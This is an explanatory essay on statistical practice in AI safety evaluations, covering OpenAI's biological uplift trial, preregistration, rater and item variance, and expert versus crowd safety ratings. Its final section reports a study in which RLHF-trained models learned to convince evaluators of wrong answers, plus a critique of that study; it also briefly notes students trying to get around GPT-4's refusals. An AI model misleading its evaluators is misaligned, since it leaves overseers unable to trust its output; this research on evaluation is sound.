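Suppose a developer asks five experts how much an answer would help an attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5, and they give it 1, 1, 1, 4 and 5. The mean score is 2.4, the median is 1 and the highest is 5. If the developer counts an answer as harmful at 3 or above, this one is harmless by the mean or the median and harmful by the highest score. Lowering the threshold to 2 makes it harmful by the mean as well, but excluding the expert who gave it a 5, perhaps for working too quickly, lowers the mean to 1.75 and makes it harmless by that measure again. There are good arguments for several of these rules. Using the highest score makes sense if one expert may have spotted something the others missed, and using the median makes sense if experts sometimes misread the question.

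The study's designers also choose which version of the model to test, how to prompt it, whether to turn off its safeguards, and what to do when it refuses to answer. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* shows how much such choices can matter when AI models take the place of human participants. It tested models for anchoring, the tendency to make estimates closer to a number one has just seen. Combining nine models with different prompts, questions, anchors and rules for outliers gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. The measured effect ranged from below zero, where the number pushed estimates away, to above 1. In people it is typically between 0.3 and 0.6.

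Some of that range reflects real differences between models and between questions, so it overstates how much a researcher could change the answer to one fixed question. But it does show that a general claim about "AI models" could depend heavily on which models and questions the paper reports. Searching like this is harder with human participants, because recruiting them takes time and money. Still, a team can try many prompts and models cheaply before recruiting anyone, and can try another exclusion rule at no extra cost once the data are in.

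In a misuse trial, a null result is reassuring, so flexible analysis can produce false reassurance instead of false alarms. Suppose a team has three independent ways to test for a real danger, each with 80% power, and reports the least alarming result. All three tests are significant only 51% of the time (0.8³), so the team misses the danger 49% of the time instead of 20%. Alternative analyses of the same data are usually correlated, so the miss rate would rise by less, but it would still rise.

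### OpenAI's biological threat study

A team can also miss a danger by being too careful about false positives, which critics accused OpenAI of doing in its 100-person uplift trial. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes the trial, which included 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. The biologists given GPT-4 had a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions. The students given GPT-4 had the standard version, and some spent a lot of time trying to get around its refusals.

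Each participant attempted five written research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. An expert graded the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation without knowing which participants had used AI, and a second expert confirmed the grades. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult participants found it. Five outcomes on five tasks in two cohorts make 50 comparisons.

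Mean accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among experts and 0.25 points higher among students. Completeness rose by 0.82 points among experts and 0.41 among students, though OpenAI warned that this might only be because people write longer answers with a model's help. The other three outcomes showed no clear change. OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 for accuracy, its threshold for concern. More people reached it with GPT-4 on almost every task, but none of these differences was significant.

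To account for running many tests, OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 50 tests, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.001. No difference was significant after the correction, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift". OpenAI added in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been the only test, because no correction would have been needed.

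The correction greatly reduced the power of this small study. With 25 people per group, a one-sided test has roughly 80% power to detect a difference of 0.7 standard deviations at the 5% level, but only about 25% at the 0.1% level. OpenAI acknowledged that the trial could detect only very large effects. It had kept the sample small partly because each additional participant would be another person with practice in finding dangerous information.

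Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that critics objected mainly to the correction. The psychologist Gary Marcus argued that Bonferroni is for fishing expeditions, in which someone runs many tests without a clear hypothesis. OpenAI, he said, needed only one test because it had an obvious hypothesis, that people with GPT-4 would be more accurate. In his view, the correction did the opposite of p-hacking by making a result that should have been significant appear non-significant.

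Marcus is right that the correction was designed for a different question. A threshold of 0.001 is suitable for testing which of 50 specific differences are real, but mean accuracy is one outcome, or two if the cohorts are analyzed separately. His other arguments are weaker. He noted that experts with GPT-4 were more likely to reach the threshold on all five tasks, which would have a 1 in 32 chance if each comparison were a coin toss. But the same 50 people did all five tasks, so a few unusually able people in the AI group could have skewed every comparison. He also noted that four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the threshold on one task, compared with one of 25 without it. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.35 for that difference, and it was one of ten such comparisons.

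OpenAI's write-up mentions no preregistration, so nothing shows that total accuracy, the outcome used in the single test, was the main outcome before the results came in. It is the natural choice, and OpenAI lists it first, but picking the outcome that works once the data are in is what Simmons and colleagues warned about, even when a critic does the picking. The trial probably gave moderate evidence that an unrestricted GPT-4 helped experts, and little evidence about students. A sentence naming the main outcome before the trial would have settled most of the argument, and Marcus asked for a larger follow-up with a single preregistered test.

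### Setting error rates in advance

OpenAI itself noted that statistical conventions mostly aim to limit false positives, but in a test for danger a false negative may do much more harm. A false positive delays or restricts a harmless model, while a false negative may lead a company to release a dangerous one without adequate safeguards.

A developer can choose a significance level with these costs in mind. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and the planned trial would detect the danger 80% of the time with a one-sided test at the 5% level. Suppose also that a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm. Counting a false alarm as one unit, the expected cost is:

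0.9 × (false-alarm rate) + 0.1 × (miss rate) × 10

| Significance level | Chance of missing a real danger | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 73% | 0.73 |
| 5% | 20% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 11% | 0.20 |
| 20% | 5% | 0.23 |
| 40% | 1% | 0.37 |

The best significance level here is a little above 10%, and a Bonferroni-style threshold of 0.1% is by far the worst in the table. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the best level is about 40%. At that level the test would flag two in five harmless models, and the developer would do better to recruit more people, which reduces both kinds of error. The inputs are guesses, but a developer who writes them down before the trial cannot adjust them afterwards to suit the result.

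The reversed test, which starts from the assumption that the uplift is dangerous, is often simpler. Its 5% error rate is the chance of wrongly ruling out a danger. It also needs no correction for multiple comparisons if a developer will call a model safe only when the data rule out a dangerous uplift on every task. A model that is dangerous on even one task would have to pass the test for that task, which happens at most 5% of the time. However, harmless models fail more often under this rule. If a harmless model has a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 59% chance of passing them all.

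*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a threshold of p < 0.005 for novel claims about AI's effects, on the grounds that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. That is sensible for claims that AI makes programmers or doctors better at their jobs, but it seems like a mistake for misuse trials, at least if readers treat results that miss the threshold as reassuring. A study with 80% power at the usual two-sided 5% level has only about 50% power at 0.5%. The guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, which at this threshold requires roughly 170 to 300 people per arm for 80% power. Few uplift trials are close to that size. The guidelines also suggest equivalence tests for researchers who expect little or no effect, and these seem a better fit for safety claims.

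### Preregistration and Registered Reports

Whatever the error rates, they mean little if the analysis can change once the data are in. Preregistration is a public, time-stamped record of a study's hypotheses, outcomes and analysis, made before the researchers see the data. For a study of whether a new safeguard makes a model's answers less dangerous, it might work like this:

1. The team writes down its hypothesis and one primary outcome, such as the median danger score from five experts for each answer.
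2. It fixes the number of answers and experts, the grounds for excluding an expert, the statistical test, and the result that would count as a failure of the safeguard.
3. It deposits the plan in a public registry such as OSF Registries or AsPredicted.
4. It collects the data, runs the planned analysis and reports the result, whatever it is.
5. It discloses any departure from the plan and labels all other analyses as exploratory.

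The team can still explore. If it notices that the safeguard fails on questions in French, it can report this, and readers will know that the pattern still needs a fresh test.

In a Registered Report, researchers send a journal their introduction, methods and analysis plan for peer review before they collect data. Reviewers can object to a weak measure or a small sample while there is still time to fix it. If they approve the plan, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. The reviewers check this after the study. The researchers therefore have much less reason to search for a positive result, and the journal cannot reject the study because its result is negative.

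*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 standard articles. Of the standard articles, 96% reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of the Registered Reports. The lower figure is much easier to believe, because if half of all hypotheses are true and studies have 90% power, about 47% of tests should come out positive.

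The comparison was not randomised, however. Many early Registered Reports were replications, and researchers may choose the format when they are unsure what they will find. Scheel and colleagues call less publication bias and fewer inflated false positives a plausible factor in the gap, and the data don't support a much stronger claim. O’Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, notes that relatively little evidence has existed on whether the format works as intended.

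The evidence is mixed for ordinary preregistration, without the advance review. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* cites smaller effects and more null results in preregistered studies as early signs of success. But a comparison of 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered found that the preregistered ones had larger samples, but not fewer positive results or smaller effects. One likely reason is that many registered plans are vague. For example, a plan to "exclude inattentive raters" that doesn't define "inattentive" leaves researchers almost as much freedom as having no plan.

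### A retracted paper on replicability

An embarrassing example of these limits comes from experts on the subject. In 2023, Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The co-authors included Brian Nosek, a leading advocate of preregistration, and Leif Nelson, who co-wrote *False-Positive Psychology*. Four laboratories discovered 16 new effects and then repeated one another's studies, using large samples, preregistration and open methods. The paper reported that 86% of the replications were significant, and that when one laboratory repeated another's finding, the effect was 97% as large as the original. It concluded that these rigorous methods justified confidence in new discoveries.

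Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer examined the project's records and found that this headline analysis was not preregistered, although the paper said it was. The project had originally set out to study whether effects shrink as researchers keep repeating them. The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. Its editors also found that the team had chosen outcomes and analyses with knowledge of the data. The team agreed to the retraction because of the incorrect statements about preregistration, but disputed the other concerns.

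The journal lost confidence in the paper's case that rigorous methods had produced the high replication rate. The individual effects may well be real, and the retraction does not show that preregistration fails. One practical lesson is that somebody has to compare the finished paper with the registered plan, because a statement that a study was preregistered is not enough. Another is that registering each experiment does not cover a conclusion drawn from all of them together. For example, an AI developer could preregister five uplift trials and still decide afterwards how to combine them into a judgment that a model is safe to release.

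### Proposals for AI studies

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* provides a template covering the model as well as the statistics. Researchers record the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, limits on how long the model may run, and how they will treat refusals. They can also register a staged plan, such as switching to harder questions if more than 90% of answers in a pilot are correct. The template is for experiments without human participants, but most of these items apply equally to an uplift trial, where the model is the treatment.

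The template's most useful addition is probably the pilot history, in which researchers disclose how many prompts and models they tried before writing the plan and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Without it, a team could search widely in private, register only the version that worked, and then confirm it. A dishonest team could still hide its search, but it would have to make a false statement on the record. According to the template, publishing code is not enough, because although anyone can rerun the code, it leaves out the analyses the researchers tried and abandoned.

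*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* directly addresses studies with human participants. Its 33 guidelines include preregistering the protocol, naming a single primary outcome, and reporting results both with and without excluded participants. Researchers who have to change a measure mid-study should report both the original and the revised analysis. The guidelines also call for an independent party to confirm that the registration was complete and came before the data, the check that the Protzko paper needed. The framework has not been tested as a whole, and the paper calls for expert review and pilots before anyone uses it to judge studies or inform policy.

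*STREAM (ChemBio)* is a standard for what a developer reports after an evaluation. Under it, the developer states which results would have ruled a dangerous capability in or out, who the graders were and how well they agreed, how uncertain the results are, and whether it registered in advance what would have proved its conclusion wrong. A developer that had properly registered this could not easily invent its overall conclusion after seeing the results. The standard's main criteria are for automated benchmarks, with only preliminary guidance on uplift studies, and they concern the quality of the report, not of the evaluation.

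Publicly registering a study plan can be risky when the plan describes steps towards a weapon. OpenAI withheld its tasks and grading rubrics for this reason. STREAM recommends leaving sensitive details out of reports, showing them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and publishing that body's statement. The same approach would work for registration. A developer could file the full plan with the institute and publish only the primary outcome, the sample size and the decision rule.

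Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) observe in *Reproducibility* that AI research venues do not require preregistration, and that workshops on it at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, attracted few submissions in 2020 and 2021. They want venues to require it. Reporting is often incomplete even for automated benchmarks, where recording the settings takes seconds. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, examined about 100,000 published benchmark results and found that 96.5% of the distinct scores lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them.

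### How common is preregistration?

Nobody seems to have counted how many human-subject studies in AI safety are preregistered. Some are, including the Active Site trial and a set of experiments on model transparency. The broadest assessment of neighbouring research, on how people work with AI, is a personal one. In *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Jason Collins (2025) says he has read hundreds of experimental papers while looking for ways to improve financial decisions. He found "negligible pre-registration", small samples and flexible analyses, as if psychology's crisis had never happened. Fewer than 10% of the papers had open data. When he emailed authors for their data, about 20% sent it within a day, mostly people in economics and business schools, and most of the rest never replied.

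These are one reader's impressions, and he did not sample the papers systematically. In the field's defence, its papers often describe new interfaces, for which a small user study is a reasonable first step. That defence is weaker when a paper also makes general claims about trust or accuracy. Collins's complaint about incentives is easy to check against the policies he quotes from major conferences, which encourage authors to share data and materials but do not require it.

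Collins doubts that the field will have a replication crisis, because rebuilding another team's custom software is too expensive for most people to try. He expects practitioners to weed out bad findings by dropping what doesn't work. That may happen with a feature that helps people notice a chatbot's mistakes, since a company can test it on thousands of users within a week. It is much less likely with studies of catastrophic misuse, because a company that wrongly concludes its model gives attackers no help may not discover its mistake until someone uses the model in an attack.

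## Raters and items are both samples

A team can follow its preregistered analysis exactly and still be much too confident in the result. If five people rate 1,000 answers each, many standard analyses treat the 5,000 ratings as independent observations, even though they come from only five people.

In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised language experiments that tested many readers on only a few words. Suppose a researcher asks 100 people to read 20 nouns and 20 verbs. If the nouns happen to be easy, almost everyone will read them faster and the p-value will be tiny, even if nouns in general are no easier than verbs. The usual analysis tested whether the difference would hold for new people, but not whether it would hold for new words. In 2012, Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny argued that social psychologists were still making this mistake with the faces and stories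 they showed participants. The remedy is to treat both the people and the items as random samples, so that both add to the uncertainty of the result.

Machine-learning researchers tend to make the opposite mistake. Nearly all of their significance tests account for the choice of items but not for variation in the responses to each item (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*).

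### Three sources of error

Suppose each rater reads two models' answers to the same question, scores both from 1 to 5, and the developer records the difference. Some people lean towards one model on almost every question, and V_rater is the variance of those leanings. Some questions favour one model whoever is reading, and V_item is the variance between questions. V_noise is everything else, such as slips, moods and one person's particular reaction to one answer. If R raters each judge the same N items, the variance of the average difference is:

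V_rater / R + V_item / N + V_noise / (R × N)

The standard error is the square root of this sum. Collecting more ratings reduces the error from noise, but the error from people's leanings shrinks only with more people, and the error from differences between questions shrinks only with more questions.

Let V_rater and V_item both be 0.04 and V_noise be 0.5. A typical rater's leaning is only 0.2 points from the average, small compared with the noise in a single rating (about 0.7 points). With 5 raters and 1,000 items, the standard error is about 0.090, and 98% of the variance comes from having so few raters. With the same number of ratings split across 50 raters and 100 items, the standard error falls to about 0.036. An analyst who treats all 5,000 ratings as independent would calculate 0.011 for either design.

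An analyst who made that mistake when comparing two equally good models would falsely find a significant difference about 81% of the time with 5 raters and 56% with 50.

Having too few items causes the same problem. If 500 people rate the same ten questions, the standard error is about 0.065, nearly all of it due to the choice of questions. If every rater judges every item and the total number of ratings is fixed, the best ratio of raters to items is V_rater to V_item. For these 5,000 ratings, that means about 71 of each, which is barely better than 50 by 100. In uplift trials, the items are the tasks. The Active Site trial had 153 participants but only five laboratory tasks, so it provides much better evidence about other novices than about other kinds of laboratory work.

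A team may leave out the rater term if its conclusion is only about the raters it used, as when a company wants to know what its own permanent review panel thinks. A claim about users or experts in general needs the term.

### The design effect

Survey statisticians express the cost of repeated ratings as a design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of ratings from each person, and ρ is the correlation between two ratings by the same person, which equals the share of the variance that comes from raters. In the example, ρ is 0.04 / 0.58, or about 0.07. With 1,000 ratings per person, the design effect is about 70, so the 5,000 ratings contain about as much information as 70 independent ones. (This version ignores the clustering of ratings by item, which matters little when there are 1,000 items.)

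One person's ratings are equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent ratings, or about 14 in this example, no matter how many answers they rate. If 500 people gave ten ratings each, the design effect would be only 1.6, and the 5,000 ratings would be equivalent to about 3,100 independent ones. The same arithmetic applies to red-teaming when one tester contributes hundreds of attacks.

### Three workers and 100 items

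The numbers in the example are invented, but they are close to estimates from real data. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) collected 117 comparisons from 41 papers at EMNLP 2019, a major conference on language technology. In each comparison, people rated a new model and its best competitor on a numerical scale. Most experiments used 100 or fewer items, and the most common number of ratings per item was three. The papers did not report the number of ratings per item for about a third of the experiments, or the number of participants for 28%.

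Card and colleagues estimated the variation between raters and between items from several large sets of ratings, then simulated experiments to find out what such studies could detect. In the setting typical of most of those datasets, raters accounted for about 7% of the variance in the difference between two models, items for 12% and noise for the rest. The simulations showed that three raters and 100 items were too few unless the true difference was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is very large. Even in a setting with less variation, detecting a difference of 0.05, equivalent to one fifth of a point on a scale from 1 to 5, took ten or more raters for 100 items.

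The variance formula gives nearly the same answer. With Card and colleagues' estimates, a study with three workers and 100 items has 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.19. Increasing the number of items to 1,000 reduces the detectable difference only to 0.18. Using 30 workers and 100 items also takes 3,000 ratings, but reduces it to 0.07. These figures are optimistic for the three-worker designs, because three raters are too few to estimate how much raters vary.

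The survey is old, but the habit seems to have lasted. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) still describes three to five ratings per item as standard practice.

### How many ratings does each item need?

Homan and colleagues argue that five to ten ratings per item are also too few for many common measures. Public datasets rarely have more than that, so they fitted statistical distributions to seven datasets and simulated additional ratings. They also simulated two models, one whose answers followed the same distribution as people's and one whose answers were slightly off. With 1,000 items, telling the two models apart took at least 25 ratings per item when the measure was mean absolute error, the average gap between a model's score for an item and people's average score for it.

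For example, suppose individual scores for an item have a standard deviation of 0.25, and the worse model's scores are too high by 0.05 on every item. If the human average and the model's average each come from five ratings, chance alone puts them about 0.13 apart, even for the perfect model. The worse model's average gap is only 0.006 larger, because its error moves it further from the measured human average on some items and closer on others, and these shifts mostly cancel out. With 100 ratings each, the gap due to chance falls to about 0.03 and the worse model's gap is 0.024 larger, which is much easier to detect.

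The best way to divide a fixed budget of ratings between more items and more ratings per item depends on the measure. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated this choice in *Forest vs Tree*. One of the datasets they imitated was DICES, in which 123 people in the United States each rated 350 chatbot conversations for safety (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*). When the measure was accuracy, meaning how often a model's most common answer matched people's, a significant result took at least 1,000 ratings, with one rating per item. When the measure compared the full spread of answers (what share of people said "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure"), 500 ratings were enough, with 80 per item.

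Extra ratings do not help accuracy because the majority vote hides the difference between the models. Suppose 70% of people call a conversation safe. A model that imitates them perfectly labels it "safe" 70% of the time, and a slightly worse model does so 64% of the time. The difference is visible over many conversations if each model gives one answer per conversation, but taking the majority of 100 answers produces "safe" for both models almost every time.

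Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, proved a related result for comparing two classifiers, programs that sort items into two categories. With a fixed number of imperfect labels, the best way to find the more accurate classifier is to label as many items as possible once each. Only the items on which the classifiers disagree matter, and each label on such an item is a vote for one of them. Suppose the better classifier is right in 55% of disagreements and each label is correct 80% of the time. With one label on each of 3,000 disagreements, the better classifier's expected lead is about 3.3 standard errors. Using a majority vote of three labels on each of 1,000 disagreements makes the votes more accurate but reduces the expected lead to about 2.5 standard errors.

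The simulations that favour many ratings per item have a weakness that matters for safety. With 80 ratings per item, a budget of 500 ratings covers only about six conversations. Six were enough in the simulations because the simulated model was worse to a similar degree on every kind of conversation, so V_item was small. A real model might handle insults and medical questions well but fail badly on self-harm, and a test with six conversations could easily miss that. Pandita and colleagues note that they did not explore other kinds of error and could not afford to collect new ratings to check their results.

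### Resampling whole raters

Both sets of simulations also treated each rating as if it came from a new person. Pandita and colleagues dropped this assumption in May 2026, using DICES, where every person rated every conversation. They used bootstrapping, a method that imitates repeating a study by drawing new samples from the data it collected. The procedure works like this:

1. Draw conversations at random from the 350, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
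2. Draw whole people from the 123 in the same way, and use all their ratings of the chosen conversations as the human verdict.
3. Keep the same conversations but draw people again, and let their ratings stand for the answers of model A, which therefore resembles people as closely as possible.
4. Create model B in the same way, then replace a fixed share of its answers with random ones.
5. Measure how much closer A is than B to the human verdict.
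6. Repeat this 1,000 times. Do the same with A's and B's answers mixed together, so that there is no real difference, and compare the two sets of results to get a p-value.

If one of the 123 people calls nearly everything unsafe, a simulated study either includes all of that person's ratings of the chosen conversations or none of them. For comparison, the team also drew raters separately for each conversation. This splits up each person's ratings, so individual habits average out too easily.

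Keeping each person's ratings together gave higher p-values. With 30% of model B's answers randomised and 5,000 ratings, the p-value for accuracy rose from 0.019 to 0.045. The budget needed for significance stayed the same for seven of the eight measures, though the team tested only a few budget sizes. The difference was much larger when only 20% of the answers were randomised, which made the models harder to tell apart. The budget then rose from 1,000 ratings to 2,500 for mean absolute error, and from 25,000 to more than 50,000, the largest budget tested, for accuracy.

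The largest budgets are rough estimates, because DICES has only 43,050 ratings and the method has to reuse them. The 123 people seem to include 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues excluded from their analysis for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label. Including them would exaggerate how much careful raters differ. However, the direction of the result is hardly in doubt, because it follows from the variance formula.

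This kind of analysis is possible only if the data show who gave each rating. Many public datasets omit this or include only the majority vote, so nobody can check how much a result depended on a few raters.

### A translation study with the opposite advice

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, recommend one rating per item. They studied machine translation, using nearly 140,000 of professional translators' ratings of short passages. Seven translators judged 15 English–German systems and six judged 13 English–Chinese ones, with three translators rating each document. Some of the "systems" were human reference translations. The researchers simulated many smaller studies by sampling from these ratings, then checked how often every significant difference between systems in one study pointed the same way in another.

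Studies with one rating per document were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings on half as many documents. Having the same translator judge every system's version of a document improved stability even more. For English–German, this roughly doubled the chance that two studies would agree, compared with assigning translations without that rule. A translator who judges all the systems is equally strict with each, so no system looks worse just because a strict translator happened to get more of its output.

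This fits the variance formula better than it first appears to. If raters do not all judge the same items, the formula still works so long as each person rates equally many items and each item gets equally many ratings. The noise term is then V_noise divided by the total number of ratings. These are some ways to spend 5,000 ratings, with the same variances as before:

| People | Items | Ratings per item | Standard error |
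|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.090 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.090 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 0.036 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.030 |
| 500 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.014 |

For a fixed group of people, spreading the ratings over more items never increases the standard error, which is why Riley and colleagues found that rating each item once was better. Their simulated studies kept the total number of ratings fixed and drew on the same six or seven translators, so only the item term could change. The simulations therefore show how often a study would agree with a repeat by those translators, but not with a repeat by new ones. If translators differ as much as the raters in the example, five people are too few, however many documents they read.

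To find out which of two models is better on average, a developer should therefore use many people and many items, with each person judging both models on the same items. One rating per item is then enough. Each item needs more ratings when the developer wants to measure disagreement between raters or reach a verdict on one particular answer. If 60% of people would call an answer unsafe, a majority of five raters will call it safe 32% of the time. With 25 raters, this falls to 15%. A developer who wants to know which answers divide people needs dozens of ratings for each one, and must use fewer items or spend more.

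Recruiting, training and checking a new rater costs more than getting another answer from an existing one, so the cheapest design usually has fewer raters than the table would suggest. For some biological risks, there may be only a handful of suitable experts. The team can ask them to rate more items, which reduces the item and noise terms, but it still has to report the uncertainty from having so few experts.

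### Demographic differences in safety ratings

The formula assumes that the raters are a random sample of the people the conclusion is about. If they all come from one narrow group, adding more of them makes the result more precise but doesn't remove any bias. The bias matters most for absolute judgments, such as the share of a model's answers that people consider unsafe. A group that is stricter overall distorts a comparison of two models less, as long as each rater judges both.

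DICES was an attempt to measure such differences. Its conversations came from people who were trying to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The recruiters aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 combinations of age group and ethnicity, and 104 raters remained after quality checks. They rated about 60% of the conversations safe and 33% unsafe, and were unsure about 6%. Which group agreed most internally depended on the measure. Latine raters agreed most on a measure of inter-rater reliability, while White raters were the most likely to choose their group's most popular answer.

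*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analysed these data along with ratings that people in the United States and India gave to another 990 conversations. In one conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied cheerfully. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.02. But the team chose this conversation from a large collection as an illustration, so chance may have widened the gap.

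The team fitted a multilevel model to all 1,340 conversations, which estimates each group's average rating while allowing every rater and every conversation to have its own baseline. Ethnicity and gender had little clear effect on their own, but ratings did differ for some combinations of the two. East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to give an answer other than "safe". Age had a clear effect, but the paper is inconsistent about its direction, since the text reports fewer "safe" ratings from older raters and a figure caption reports fewer "unsafe" ones.

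The estimates for combined groups, such as East Asian women, are based on few people. The study has more than 100,000 rater-conversation pairs but only 252 raters, of whom 24 were in the paper's East Asian category and ten were Indigenous. Because of the design effect, the precision of a comparison between groups depends mainly on how many people are in each group. A second sample of a dozen or so East Asian women could easily give a different answer.

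The demographic categories in the statistical model also left at least 70% of the variance in ratings unexplained, and probably a good deal more. Ethnicity, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection together accounted for about 28% of the variance, or 30% when ethnicity was allowed to interact with the others. These figures overstate the role of demographics because they include phase, which was associated with the largest differences. Both the raters and the conversations changed between phases, so some of those differences come from the conversations.

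A developer still has reason to recruit a varied group, because a pool without Black raters would probably have misjudged the lynching conversation. But one or two people from each demographic group are not enough. Two White men in their thirties can disagree about a chatbot's answer as much as any other two people, so each group needs enough members for their individual differences to average out.

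## Experts and crowds: when their judgments differ

A developer has to decide how many raters to recruit and whether to use crowdworkers or experts, who are more expensive and harder to find. When the two groups disagree, whether to trust the experts depends on the reason for the disagreement, but developers tend to assume that the experts are right.

### Three reasons for a gap

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to come off an antidepressant, and it suggests stopping today and taking long walks. Crowdworkers rate the answer as safe and psychiatrists rate it as unsafe. There are at least three possible explanations:

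- The psychiatrists know that stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms, and the crowdworkers don't.
- Both groups know about withdrawal, but the crowdworkers care more about respecting the user's decision.
- The crowdworkers think "safe" means free of offensive content, while the psychiatrists think it means medically sound.

The ratings alone would look the same in all three cases, so a researcher needs other data. One option is an experiment on the crowdworkers. A random third of them read a short note about withdrawal before rating the answer, another third get a clearer instruction ("rate the likely effect on the user's health"), and the rest get neither. If the note moves their ratings to where the psychiatrists' are, the gap was mostly about knowledge. If the instruction does, they had read the task differently. If neither helps, and both groups give similar estimates of how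 likely and how bad withdrawal would be, they probably weigh the harms differently. (The note may also hint at the answer the researcher wants, so it would be wise to give some people a note about an irrelevant side effect.)

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) try to find out why raters disagree from the labels they have already given. They distinguish mistakes in carrying out the task, which call for better quality control; ambiguous safety policies, which call for clearer ones; and differing values, which call for a discussion about whose views should count. Their method checks each text for 483 concepts, such as ammunition, and works out which ones make a particular rater more likely to say "unsafe". It could reveal, for instance, that a rater is reacting to the user's question when the instructions were to judge only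 the chatbot's reply.

This takes the raters no extra time, but it cannot separate knowledge from values. A rater who ignores mentions of a certain drug may not know that the drug is dangerous, or may not mind. Oesterling and colleagues also acknowledge that ambiguity and values are hard to separate, because clarifying a policy often means making a value choice. For example, in *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of people who rated AI-generated images for safety, the raters had different people in mind when they judged harm to "others". Naming those people in the instructions would also mean deciding whose safety matters.

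Some comparisons of experts and lay people cannot show why the two groups' ratings differ. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated the same AI answers to 30 medical questions from an online forum. The physicians scored medical accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while the lay people scored trustworthiness, ease of understanding and how easy the advice was to act on. Any gap between the groups could come from these different criteria as easily as from the raters.

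It also matters who counts as an expert. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked people whether "they" in a text referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers who had declared expertise in English language were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who had not and 80.8% for local students with training in the subject. The recruitment platform's description of the expertise may not have made clear that it meant linguistics, according to the paper. Anyone who relied on that label would have wrongly concluded that expertise makes no difference.

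### Fluent mistakes

Crowds are especially likely to misjudge answers that are well written but false. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained smaller models to imitate ChatGPT. Crowdworkers rated the imitations as competitive with ChatGPT, but more targeted tests showed that the models had picked up its style and little of its factual accuracy.

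Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, found something similar with medical advice. Four physicians graded the accuracy of GPT-3's answers to patients' questions. Then 96 online participants, who did not know where the answers came from, judged whether each one was valid. They accepted 95% of the AI answers that the physicians had graded highly accurate, 87% of those graded less accurate, and 81% of answers written by doctors.

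The participants' lack of medical knowledge probably explains much of the gap between their judgments and the physicians', but the study may exaggerate it. An answer counted as "low accuracy" if one physician called it accurate and the other three said "maybe", so not all low-accuracy answers were wrong. The physicians also seem to have known that an AI had written the answers they graded. In a follow-up, physicians who knew the source rated the AI answers as significantly less accurate than the doctors' answers, while six other physicians who did not know the source saw no significant difference. Some of the errors that lay people seemed to miss may therefore reflect the physicians' distrust of AI.

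If people approve of fluent mistakes, training a model on their approval could teach it to make more of them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that this happens. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people approve of, or that a program trained on people's choices predicts they would approve of. The study's participants had three to ten minutes to check a model's answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming problems. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing participants that the answers were correct, but no better at the tasks.

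Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, and found serious problems. In the reading task, the program that assigned rewards was never given the story. The model in training was given only the beginning, which in about 87% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct. When they gave both programs the full story and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%.

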